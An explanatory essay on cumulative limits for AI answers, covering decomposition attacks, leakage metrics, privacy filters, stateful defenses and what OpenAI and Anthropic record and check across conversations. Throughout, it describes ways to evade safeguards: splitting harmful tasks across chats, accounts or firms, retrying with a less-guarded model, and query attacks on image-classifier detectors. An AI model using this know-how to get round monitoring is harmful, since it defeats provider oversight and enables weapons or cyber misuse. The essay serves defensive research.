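# Tracking what each user has been told: query histories as the basis for cumulative limits on AI answers

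## Why a cumulative limit needs a memory

A cumulative limit on AI answers is a cap on the total hazardous information or help that one person may get from an AI service over many answers. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most services built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, judge only the current request. This is a stateless safeguard, meaning one that checks a single request or conversation without reference to earlier ones. A stateful safeguard uses a stored record of earlier requests or answers. A cumulative limit has to be stateful, because enforcing a cap on a total requires knowing how much of it has been used. It is harder to decide what the record must contain and whose requests it should add together, and both depend on how hazard builds up from one answer to the next.

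### Questions that pass one at a time

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) opens with a case from January 2025. A man who had used ChatGPT in his planning blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died and seven people were injured. Brown and colleagues stress that he asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than simply asking how to build a bomb. They take the list from an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), which describes the injuries as minor.

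The case doesn't clearly show that a limit needs memory across conversations. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports more than 17 prompts within about an hour, in plain English, some of them about obtaining explosives and setting them off. If those prompts were all in one conversation, a monitor that read the whole conversation could have caught the pattern without any memory of other conversations. It is also unclear how much the answers helped him. OpenAI told CBS News (*Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*) that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and warned against harmful or illegal activities.

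A second example from Brown and colleagues fits better. Fraudulent job applicants used language models at each step of recruitment, for cover letters and then for interview questions. Honest applicants make the same requests, so the provider had to look at sequences of requests from many users to detect the fraud.

This tactic is called a decomposition attack. The attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, then combines the answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from a jailbreak, which tries to make the model produce a forbidden text. In a decomposition attack, the model never produces one. The version published in 2025 gives the example of "How do I scam the elderly?", a question that a filter should stop. An attacker could instead ask about common scams, ways to gain someone's trust and how to befriend an older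 person. These questions are all permissible, and a worried daughter or a new care worker might ask any of them.

The 2024 experiments also measured this effect, though with models that are now old. A small model answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry by sending sub-questions to a larger model whose inputs and outputs were filtered. A typical attack took six exchanges. With Mistral-7B as the small model, the biology attacks raised 0.34 filter flags each, compared with 1.15 for a standard jailbreaking method, and gained about twice as much information as that method. On chemistry, the difference in information gained was not statistically significant. The questions are a proxy, and domain experts did not regard them as explicitly dangerous, so the experiments measure how information gets past filters rather than how much damage it could do.

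### A conversation, an account and a person

A service that keeps a record has to choose a unit of accumulation, the entity whose requests it adds together. The conversation is the easiest unit to use, because the model already has the earlier turns in view, but it is also the easiest to escape. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* that a user can escape the monitored history by switching threads, starting a fresh chat or moving to another interface. Their harmless analogy is a robotics project that someone splits into separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions have little in common on the surface, but one person can still combine the answers.

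An account links the conversations held under one login, but one person can have several accounts. After the violence at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had shut down an account of the perpetrator in June 2025. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but the company discovered the second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. A family or an office may also share one login, and a limit on that login would count each person's questions against the others.

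Sun and colleagues make this precise with two terms. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can associate with each other by its own rules, using accounts, timing, routing and other metadata. An *access coalition* is a party that can pool all the answers it receives, whether it is one person with five accounts or five people with one account each. A cumulative limit is meant to bind the coalition, but the service can observe only the linkable groups. To match groups to coalitions, it relies on linkage, its ability to tell that two requests come from the same person or group of people. Linkage can fail by splitting one actor into several or by merging strangers into one.

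### Putting a number on what an answer gives away

Talk of a budget assumes that hazardous help comes in amounts. Glukhov and colleagues supply a way to measure it, which they call impermissible information leakage. Take a question *q* that the service does not want to answer, with correct answer *a\**. Let *p*(before) be the probability that the adversary assigns to *a\** at the start, and *p*(after) the probability once the adversary has seen the service's replies. Then

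leakage = *p*(after) × log [ *p*(after) / *p*(before) ]

The logarithm measures how far the adversary's belief has moved, and the factor in front weights this by where the belief ends up. The paper gives an example to explain the weighting. Moves from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone scores them equally, although the second adversary still has almost no idea of the answer. With the weighting (and natural logarithms), the first move scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02. The general version of the measure counts only belief in harmful answers, so becoming certain of a harmless answer to a dangerous question adds nothing to the score.

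A language model can give different replies to the same question, so the guarantee concerns expected leakage, the average over the replies it might give. Glukhov and colleagues say that a mechanism satisfies (*k*, ε) information censorship if, for every prior belief in a stated collection and every choice of *k* questions, the expected leakage from all *k* replies together is at most ε. In symbols:

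max over prior beliefs and over *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ of expected leakage(*k* replies) ≤ ε

Checking every combination of *k* questions is hopeless in practice. A designer would much rather bound each reply separately and derive the total. Glukhov and colleagues prove a theorem for this, on the assumption that the adversary can use independent context windows (the context window is the text the model has in view when it replies). The mechanism then cannot take earlier exchanges into account. If each single reply leaks at most ε, then

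expected leakage(*k* replies) ≤ *k* × ε + a term for dependence between the replies

The dependence term is zero if, given the adversary's starting beliefs, the model's replies are deterministic or independent of each other. In that case, if ε is 0.01, a hundred replies leak at most 1.0 and a thousand leak at most 10. The theorem caps the total at 1.0 only if something stops the adversary at the hundredth reply, which requires counting replies across all the context windows the adversary opens. A mechanism with no memory can't keep that count, so it can only limit the leakage per answer.

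A service could avoid counting by making ε so small that no realistic number of questions adds up to much. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that could do this. The service returns the model's reply with a probability equal to ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing single question, and otherwise returns a safe string such as a blank. Suppose that question leaks 0.3 on average and the service wants to stay under a total of 1.0 even for someone who asks a thousand questions. Then ε must be 0.001, and the service gives a real reply one time in 300. Honest users get blanks just as often, and their expected benefit falls in the same proportion, so I doubt anyone would pay for such a service.

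### Budgets in database privacy

Database researchers have worked with budgets of this kind for years. Differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics from personal records, limits how much any one record can change the probabilities of the published results. A parameter, also written ε, measures the privacy loss of each query. Under the basic composition theorem, queries with losses ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) covers the case where the analyst decides along the way how many queries to run and how much loss to allow for each. It defines a *privacy filter*, which is given a budget in advance and outputs "continue" or "halt" after each round, so that the interaction stops before the loss exceeds the budget. A *privacy odometer* has no budget and only reports a running upper bound on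 the loss. Adding up the losses as they occur gives a valid filter and a valid odometer. In lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, the simplest filter answers a query and subtracts its loss from the budget if enough remains, and otherwise refuses.

More sophisticated ways of adding up privacy losses need more care. Rogers and colleagues show that a tighter composition theorem, under which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, stops being valid if one just plugs in the losses as they occur. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for exact accounting, which tracks the whole distribution of each query's privacy loss. A filter based on exact accounting does not, in general, stay within its stated bound when an analyst chooses queries based on earlier answers.

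The analogy between differential privacy and limits on AI answers has two weak points. A privacy budget covers a dataset, so the curator can count every query against it without knowing who asked, but an AI service that limits what one person learns would have to work out which queries came from that person. The service would also have to estimate how hazardous a paragraph of chemistry is, whereas the designer of a differentially private system can prove a bound on the privacy loss from each query, based on the noise added to the answer.

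### Five answers at 0.3

The arithmetic of a filter still applies. In an invented example, a person has a budget of 1.0 and asks for five answers in five separate conversations. Each answer reduces the remaining budget by 0.3.

| Conversation | Charge | Decision on the answer alone | Total if the service answers | Decision on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | allow | 0.3 | allow |
| 2 | 0.3 | allow | 0.6 | allow |
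| 3 | 0.3 | allow | 0.9 | allow |
| 4 | 0.3 | allow | 1.2 | refuse |
| 5 | 0.3 | allow | 1.2 | refuse |

A stateless safeguard compares each answer's 0.3 with the threshold of 1.0 separately, so it releases all five answers, for a total of 1.5. Lowering the threshold does not help much. Any threshold above 0.3 still lets all five through, and any threshold below 0.3 blocks every such answer for everyone, including the many people who want only one. The stateful safeguard releases three answers, for a total of 0.9. It refuses the fourth request, although that request is no worse than the first, because answering it would bring the total to 1.2.

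If the same person uses two accounts, with three conversations on one and two on the other, the totals are 0.9 and 0.6. Both are within budget, so the system again gives all five answers. It adds correctly but keeps a total for each account when it should keep one for each person.

### What the service has to store

The ledger is the stored record from which the service works out how much of a budget a user has used. In the example, it can be a single number per user if charges simply add up. The service can then delete the questions and answers as soon as it has updated the number, but it still needs a way to find a returning user's number.

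*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a running total of this sort to guard against an AI agent leaking a secret, such as a password, one character per turn. A trained estimator scores the leakage of each turn, and the monitor sums the scores. As the sum approaches a chosen budget, the monitor warns, sanitizes the output or blocks it. The paper explicitly avoids calling this a hard security budget. The estimator rests on a lower bound on the information released, so the true total may be higher than the recorded one. Any running total of scores estimated by a model can be too low in this way, even if the scores are added correctly.

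More basically, the hazards of separate answers often do not add up to the hazard of having them all. Someone who asks the same question three times has learned its answer once, but a running total counts it three times. A running total can also undercount, which is the dangerous error. Each of three answers may be nearly useless without the other two, so almost all the hazard arrives with the last. In such cases the amount to count is history-dependent: the service cannot determine it without looking at what the user already has.

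Under the leakage formula, the scores for separate replies can add up to less than the score for the whole exchange. For example, a person guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question starts with a 0.25 probability of choosing the right answer. One reply raises that probability to 0.5, and a second raises it to 1. Scored one at a time, the replies leak about 0.35 and 0.69, or 1.04 in total, but scoring the change from start to finish gives 1.39. The gap closes on average if the person's expectations about the replies are well calibrated, but a ledger has to account for what one particular user received.

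Sun and colleagues model the extreme case, in which a harmful task requires a certain set of pieces. Each released answer adds the pieces it contains to the recipient's ledger, and the task succeeds exactly when the ledger holds the full set. If a task needs pieces A, B and C, the sequence A, B, C completes it but A, A, A does not, so counting answers cannot distinguish the two sequences. The service has to store *which* pieces it has released to each user, and it needs a catalogue, drawn up in advance, of the pieces that matter.

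Databases offer another precedent, called query auditing. Lecture slides from the University of Texas describe an online auditor, which checks whether the answer to each new query, combined with past answers, would reveal something forbidden. Suppose an analyst already has the total of all salaries in a department and asks for the total without the director's. The second query looks as harmless as the first, but the difference between the two answers is the director's salary. An auditor that kept only a count of queries would miss this disclosure.

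No one has a complete list of the pieces of information that could be hazardous when combined in open-ended conversation. To recognize combinations nobody listed beforehand, a service has to keep something close to the text itself, so that it can recheck old answers in light of a new request. Safety and privacy conflict most here, because the record that supports the best judgment is also the most revealing. Whatever the service keeps, it must also set a window (the span of time or number of queries for which past requests still count) and a retention period, after which it deletes the data.

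### A working model from image classification

Engineers built stateful defenses for image classifiers before they built them for chatbots, and much of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work. These defenses are meant to stop query-based black-box attacks, in which the attacker looks for changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but make the classifier mislabel it, for instance to get past an identity check. Without access to the classifier's internals, the attacker can only submit images and observe the labels or scores it returns. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that such attacks typically submit many slightly different versions of one image and use the outputs to learn which changes help. Each image is an ordinary input, but the large number of near-copies reveals the attack.

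Feng and colleagues break the defenses down into parts that sit around the classifier:

- The *feature extractor* turns each incoming image into a compact representation, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar images near each other) or a hash (a short fingerprint).
- The *query store* holds the representations of past queries, up to some finite capacity.
- The *similarity procedure* measures how close the new query is to its nearest neighbors in the store.
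- The *action function* decides whether the query is too close to an earlier one, and if so rejects it or bans the account.

If the query is not too close to a stored one, the classifier answers as usual. The threshold for "too close" helps determine the false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests or users that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks. The designs also differ in whose queries they store together. One that Feng and colleagues call OSD keeps a separate store for each account, compares a new image with its 50 nearest neighbors there, and bans the account if it finds a match. Another, Blacklight, keeps one store of hashes for all users and rejects the matching query.

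Proposals for language models use the same parts, but resemblance between queries is less useful there. Near-copies of an image can be grouped by how they look, whereas questions about battery chemistry and motor torque are related only by what someone means to build. Liao and colleagues point out that ordinary semantic search returns past queries with similar wording that may serve quite different ends. A query store for language therefore needs a measure of shared purpose, which is much harder to specify than a distance between pixels. Even a perfect measure would only find the earlier requests that bear on the new one. The service would still have to work out how much their answers add up to, and whether the next one takes the user over the limit.

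## What AI companies record and check across conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic already store much of the text that a ledger would need, but neither company's documentation sets a cumulative limit based on it. Both accept that harm can build up across requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, assumes that someone can assemble a harmful workflow from individually allowed steps spread over several sessions, accounts, products or tools. On biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single response that slips past one safeguard, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to succeed.

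Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. This leaves much the same trail as the near-copies of an image that stateful defenses look for. Anthropic adds that its classifiers can detect espionage and data extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together.

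A company can use earlier conversations to personalize its answers, to review an account and perhaps ban it, or to decide whether to give the next answer. Only a check made before the next answer can enforce a cumulative limit, because a later ban comes too late to withhold the piece of information that completes a set. Users may mistake a monitor that reads only the current conversation for one that also checks their earlier conversations, because they see the same refusal either way.

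### How long the records last

A safeguard can look back only as far as the company's records go. The retention periods below for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and those for the API, which developers use to build on OpenAI's models, come from the company's developer documentation. The periods for saved, deleted and incognito chats with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, are those Anthropic gives for its commercial products. Safety scores are the outputs of the classifiers that screen chats.

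| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged chats | Longer if security or the law requires it; no fixed period | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores | No period stated | Up to 7 years, for flagged chats |
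| API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days by default | At least 30 days by default for the strongest models |
| Prompts and answers under zero data retention | Not kept, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Not kept, but most customers can't use the strongest models this way |

Both companies keep data longer where the law requires it, for example under a court order. An employer can set a retention policy that deletes ChatGPT conversations sooner.

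Anthropic says the two-year and seven-year periods also apply to consumer plans, but only when its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy. The company can therefore keep a chat's score for years after deleting its text. A successful decomposition attack consists mostly of questions that raise no flag. If the user deletes those conversations, their text is due to disappear within a month, while a direct question that is flagged may stay on record for years.

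### Personalization and single-conversation monitors

ChatGPT's memory feature is the most visible record of past conversations, but it is a poor basis for a cumulative limit because the user controls it. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes a mode that creates no new memories and lets the user decide, before the first message, whether ChatGPT may draw on existing ones. OpenAI adds that turning memory off does not turn off safety features, which may still use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

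Most of the live monitoring that OpenAI describes for Astra works within a conversation. A fast classifier first flags messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For flagged messages, a slower model trained to reason about safety classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text until a separate check has finished.

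These monitors can catch someone who works up to a dangerous request over twenty messages in one chat, but they may miss the same person if they spread those messages over twenty chats.

### Reviews that can end in a ban

Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one. For cybersecurity, OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts at exploit chaining (combining several software flaws in one attack). For biology and chemistry, it looks for repeated attempts to get practical help that its policies forbid. The company may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, suspend it, or ban it. It may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, a program that gives vetted researchers and security professionals more freedom. OpenAI admits that account-level enforcement is a coarse tool in fields where the same knowledge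 can be used for both attack and defense.

According to its API documentation, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. OpenAI does not publish how many requests count as "repeatedly".

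An organization here may be a company whose app has thousands of users. If OpenAI can't tell which user sent each request, it can only count all their requests together, so one person's misuse counts against everyone. It therefore asks developers to attach a *safety identifier* to each request. This is a stable code for the individual user, which a developer can make by hashing an email address. OpenAI can then block one user's identifier without blocking the whole app.

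Safety identifiers are the closest thing in this documentation to an ID that could link each person to a record of what they have been told, and a record that relied on them would have the same weaknesses. OpenAI recommends them but does not require them. They do not carry over automatically between its APIs or between sessions, so the developer has to send the same value each time. For people who have not logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID instead, which would limit the record to a single visit. OpenAI also leaves it to the developer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

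OpenAI had the same problem with its own accounts in the Tumbler Ridge case. The company also says it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block stays in place.

Linking queries can also merge different people into one record. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief's requests then sit in the same record as those of the firm's employees. A simple total would count the thief's answers toward the firm's limit, and the thief might stay under a limit set high enough for a busy security team. To address this, Anthropic watches for abnormal behavior in the traffic, which also requires a record of what is normal for that customer. The company refers to "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks,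 but gives no counts and does not walk through a case, so readers cannot check how often the pattern became visible only across sessions.

### Live checks that use earlier conversations

OpenAI has one well-documented system that reads earlier conversations before ChatGPT answers. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about safety-relevant parts of earlier chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. For example, someone might write about wanting to hurt a former colleague, then ask in a new chat a week later how to find out where a person works. The second question is ordinary on its own, but with a note about the first conversation, ChatGPT can refuse to give details or try to calm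 the situation.

OpenAI tested the feature on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with scenarios spread over several conversations. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures are hard to interpret because the company gives no starting rates. If 52% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%. The tests used deliberately difficult cases, so they do not measure how often the feature helps or misfires in ordinary use.

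OpenAI also graded the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In May, OpenAI wrote only that it "may explore" similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. In its September system card, it reported testing the feature, now called safety context, on conversations about self-harm and violence.

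Extending the summaries to biology would not by itself produce a cumulative limit. OpenAI designed them to pick up signs of distress or harmful intent, but a cumulative limit needs a ledger of what the service has told the user. If someone calmly collects pieces A, B and C in three separate chats and never hints at a motive, the summarizing model may have nothing to record.

In June 2026 OpenAI described on a help page a system closer to a running count. It could apply extra safety checks because of the content of the current request, or because the account had recently made a high volume of biology or cybersecurity requests that its systems classified as potentially risky. In the high-volume case, the checks could temporarily apply to every request from the account, whatever its subject. OpenAI planned to apply them across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, so that activity in one could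 affect the other. The checks ended once recent activity fell, and new risky activity extended them.

In budget terms, this is a total for each account over a moving window. But it counts only requests that look risky on their own, so the innocuous pieces of a decomposition attack add nothing. Glukhov and colleagues measured an average of 0.34 filter flags per biology attack, so at least 66% of those attacks raised no flags and would have left a counter based on that filter at zero. An account over the threshold also got a slower, closer check of each request, whereas a user who has exhausted a budget gets a refusal. The account's user could even retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model that did not use these checks.

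By July, OpenAI had removed the account-level explanation from the page. The newer version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still describes an automated check before a response but no longer lists what triggers it. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the system or only its description.

The September system card shows that an account's history can still affect later answers. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, including most dual-use ones (those with both harmless and harmful applications) that it would normally answer. OpenAI has also "expanded the context" available to its monitors for these users, but does not specify how far back that context reaches. Such a system needs very little live memory, because a slow review of the account produces a label, and the service needs only that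 label to choose the stricter setting. The label does not record which pieces of information the user already has, so the service cannot use it to detect when the next answer would complete a set.

Anthropic's retention pages describe real-time classifiers and automated analysis of stored traffic, but not a check of a person's earlier conversations before Claude replies.

### Customers who do not let the provider keep a history

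Some business customers choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they hold other people's confidential information. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems that worked under this arrangement evaluated each interaction individually. They could not take a customer's earlier requests into account because OpenAI had promised not to keep them.

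Zero data retention might still allow OpenAI to keep a running sum of risk scores, although OpenAI does not say that it does. Its API documentation separates customer content from metadata derived from it, such as classifier outputs, and the exclusion from its abuse logs covers the content. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for a particular model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. After notifying the customer in writing, it may keep and review the content that its classifiers flag.

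Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days of retention for its strongest models, which it calls covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, along with their successors up to version 5.2, which joined the list on November 9. The rule also applies on other companies' cloud platforms, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the change would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

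Both companies have since proposed ways to examine a history without holding it in readable form. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide on enforcement, and the customer receives the full alert. In a hypothetical example that OpenAI gave to Axios and Channel Insider repeated, someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

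Anthropic developed its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, through talks with more than 100 customers. Its automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Customers can keep this traffic in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This leaves more of the judgment to the customer than OpenAI's design does, which suits a bank with a trained security team, but a careless or complicit customer could ignore the flags.

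Anthropic planned to roll the system out in phases, beginning in the fall of 2026. In the meantime, it lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. These customers can therefore use Anthropic's most capable generally available model, though the company considers this arrangement insufficient for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. The real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption.

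Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Customer-held storage also limits whose requests a system can add together. If two firms keep their histories in separate stores under separate keys, a monitor that reads one store cannot compare its text with the other's. Someone who split a task between the two firms' services could be detected only through any alerts that each half raised on its own.

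### Thresholds without a published number

None of these documents sets a numerical cap on how much hazardous information one person may receive. The figures the companies publish are time periods: the seven days an organization usually has after a warning, the 30 days that logs are kept, and the two years for flagged chats and seven years for their scores. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests or the amount of text in a given period, doesn't limit hazardous information specifically. It counts a question about bread the same as a question about a toxin, and it resets when the period ends.

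Bans take some account of hazard, but they respond to what a user has tried to get. A user banned after twenty refused requests may have learned nothing dangerous. A cumulative limit would have to treat that user as further from the cap than a user in good standing who learned a good deal from twenty questions that all looked harmless.

OpenAI may well use numbers internally, since it refers to "defined" risk thresholds for accounts. It keeps parts of its safeguards report private because they could help attackers, and an attacker who knew the exact threshold would know how much risky activity an account could have before crossing it. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot check how many harmless accounts cross the threshold, or whether it is at all related to how much dangerous help a user has received.

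## The case for a history for each account

The case for keeping a history for each account rests on the idea that a sequence of requests can reveal misuse even when no single request does. OpenAI's account reviews rest on the same idea, and Brown and colleagues apply it to language models. They want the provider to track what each user does under a stable account and block that user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse, without affecting other users. The account is the obvious unit for adding up requests because it already links a person's conversations and the company can block it. Counting by account also keeps one person's questions from using up another's allowance.

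Even Sun and colleagues, who set out to find the limits of these defenses, assume that a monitor can stop a decomposition attack if it correctly groups all the requests that serve one attacker's task. An account's history groups those requests if they all come from that account, but the service still has to recognize the harmful sequence among them.

### Near-copies of one image

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first defense that uses a history of queries to catch people trying to fool an image classifier. Feng and colleagues call this design OSD. The classifier returns only a label, and an attacker might want a picture of a dog to get the label "truck".

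Two well-known attacks use trial and error to make a classifier label a picture of a dog as a truck. NES tries many small random variations of the current image and uses the labels to estimate which changes help. The Boundary Attack starts from an image of a real truck and changes it step by step toward the dog picture, staying just within the range of images that the classifier labels a truck.

An encoder, a small neural network, turns each image into a list of 256 numbers for the user's query store. Chen and colleagues train it on pairs of images to produce similar lists for a picture and a shifted, rotated or brightened copy of it, and dissimilar lists for unrelated pictures. Comparing raw pixels would work less well, because a slight shift can change most pixel values even though the picture looks the same. The lists also take up less room than the images, which the service does not have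 to keep.

The detector then finds the 50 stored images nearest to the new one and averages their distances:

*d*(*x*) = (1/50) × the sum of ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*xᵢ*)‖ over the 50 nearest stored images *xᵢ*

Here *E*(*x*) is the list of numbers for image *x*, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. If *d*(*x*) falls below a threshold, the detector flags the image as part of an attack. The service can then ban the account immediately, or wait for a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which image was flagged.

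Chen and colleagues set the threshold at the value that would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order. They chose 50 neighbors as a compromise. Averaging over more neighbors allows a higher threshold at the same false alarm rate, which makes the detector harder to evade, but the gain levels off at around 50. Using more neighbors also delays the first alarm, because the detector can't flag anything until it has stored that many images.

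The 0.1% rate is per image, not per customer. A customer who sends 10,000 unrelated photographs could expect about ten false flags, and the first would be enough for a ban. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

### The price of a detection

They tested the defense on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes. The figures are averages for producing one mislabeled image.

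| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |

Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the defense made them expensive. Each time the service detects an attack, it bans the account, and the attacker has to open another to continue. Chen and colleagues assume that opening an account involves some practical hurdle, such as providing a valid credit card or phone number. At a hypothetical price of $2 per account, one mislabeled image would cost $576 with the Boundary Attack and almost $13,000 with NES. If accounts are free and a script can open them, the number of detections matters much less.

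*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains why the last column shows 51 twice. A new account starts with an empty history, and the detector must collect 50 images before it can judge the 51st. It can fire at most once every 51 queries, and in these tests it did so nearly every time it could.

Zheng and colleagues tried the same detector on another attack, in which someone repurposes a company's image classifier, for example to sort photographs of skin lesions. The detector fired 83% to 97% of the times it could have. In the most detectable case, 51,480 queries set off 980 detections. Attackers who first prepared on a model of their own needed far fewer queries, as few as 4,680, and these set off 73 to 78 detections.

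None of these attackers tried to hide from the detector. Chen and colleagues separately test one way of hiding, which they call query blinding, where the attacker disguises each image before sending it.

A language model service that wants to limit hazardous answers can't wait for 51 requests, because the decomposition attacks that Glukhov and colleagues measured typically took six. It has to detect misuse from a user's history much sooner, and from weaker signs than near-copies.

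### Monitors that start again with every chat

Several recent monitors for language models keep a history, but only within one conversation. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Highflame. After every turn, the monitor updates a list of 2,048 numbers that summarizes the conversation so far. It then combines this summary with the newest message to judge whether the user is working toward a jailbreak.

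Albrethsen and colleagues tested it on 210 jailbreaks spread over several turns and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83% of the jailbreaks, after 4.24 turns on average. Of its alarms, 86% were correct, which means it falsely flagged about 28 of the harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best competitors. Detecting these jailbreaks is easier than detecting a decomposition attack, though, because a jailbreak eventually has to draw out something forbidden.

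Albrethsen and colleagues also found that a longer history can make a general safety classifier worse. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.51 when given the last five turns and 0.42 when given the whole conversation. They think the harmless turns obscure the few that matter. An account's history can be far longer than any one conversation, so a provider that wants better judgments has to select from it or summarize it before passing it to a classifier.

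Sun and colleagues describe three more monitors of this kind. DecomposedHarm accumulates evidence over a dialogue, and Paranoid Monitors separates tracking from judging. TurnGate is the closest to a cumulative limit, because it looks for the earliest answer that would complete a harmful capability. According to Sun and colleagues, all three get their good results when the monitor has access to the whole history from which the attacker combines answers.

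With an account history, the evidence carries over from chat to chat, so a user who wants to start without a history has to open a new account.

### Questions worth splitting up

To test a defense that follows users from chat to chat, Brown and colleagues needed questions that the guarded model would not answer directly and that freely available models could not answer. Otherwise, an attacker would have no reason to split up a question. Existing tests did not meet the first requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

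Brown and colleagues therefore built a new set, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more harmful ones on the same topics.
2. The researchers kept the questions on which three strong models that were willing to answer (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) all agreed. They treated the agreed answer as correct.
3. From these, they kept the questions that the Claude models refused.
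4. Finally, they kept the questions that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four runs out of five.

This left 50 biology questions, and the researchers also made 15 in cybersecurity. The main text gives 4,800 starting candidates, but the three rounds of generation in the appendix add up to 7,500. By either count, at most about 1% of the candidates became final biology questions. The second step is the weakest, because a question passes if all three models make the same mistake.

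In this attack, much as in Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, a weak model sends parts of each question to a strong, guarded one. The table shows the share of biology questions that the attacker got right. In the last column, the weak model had extra training in splitting questions.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
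| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
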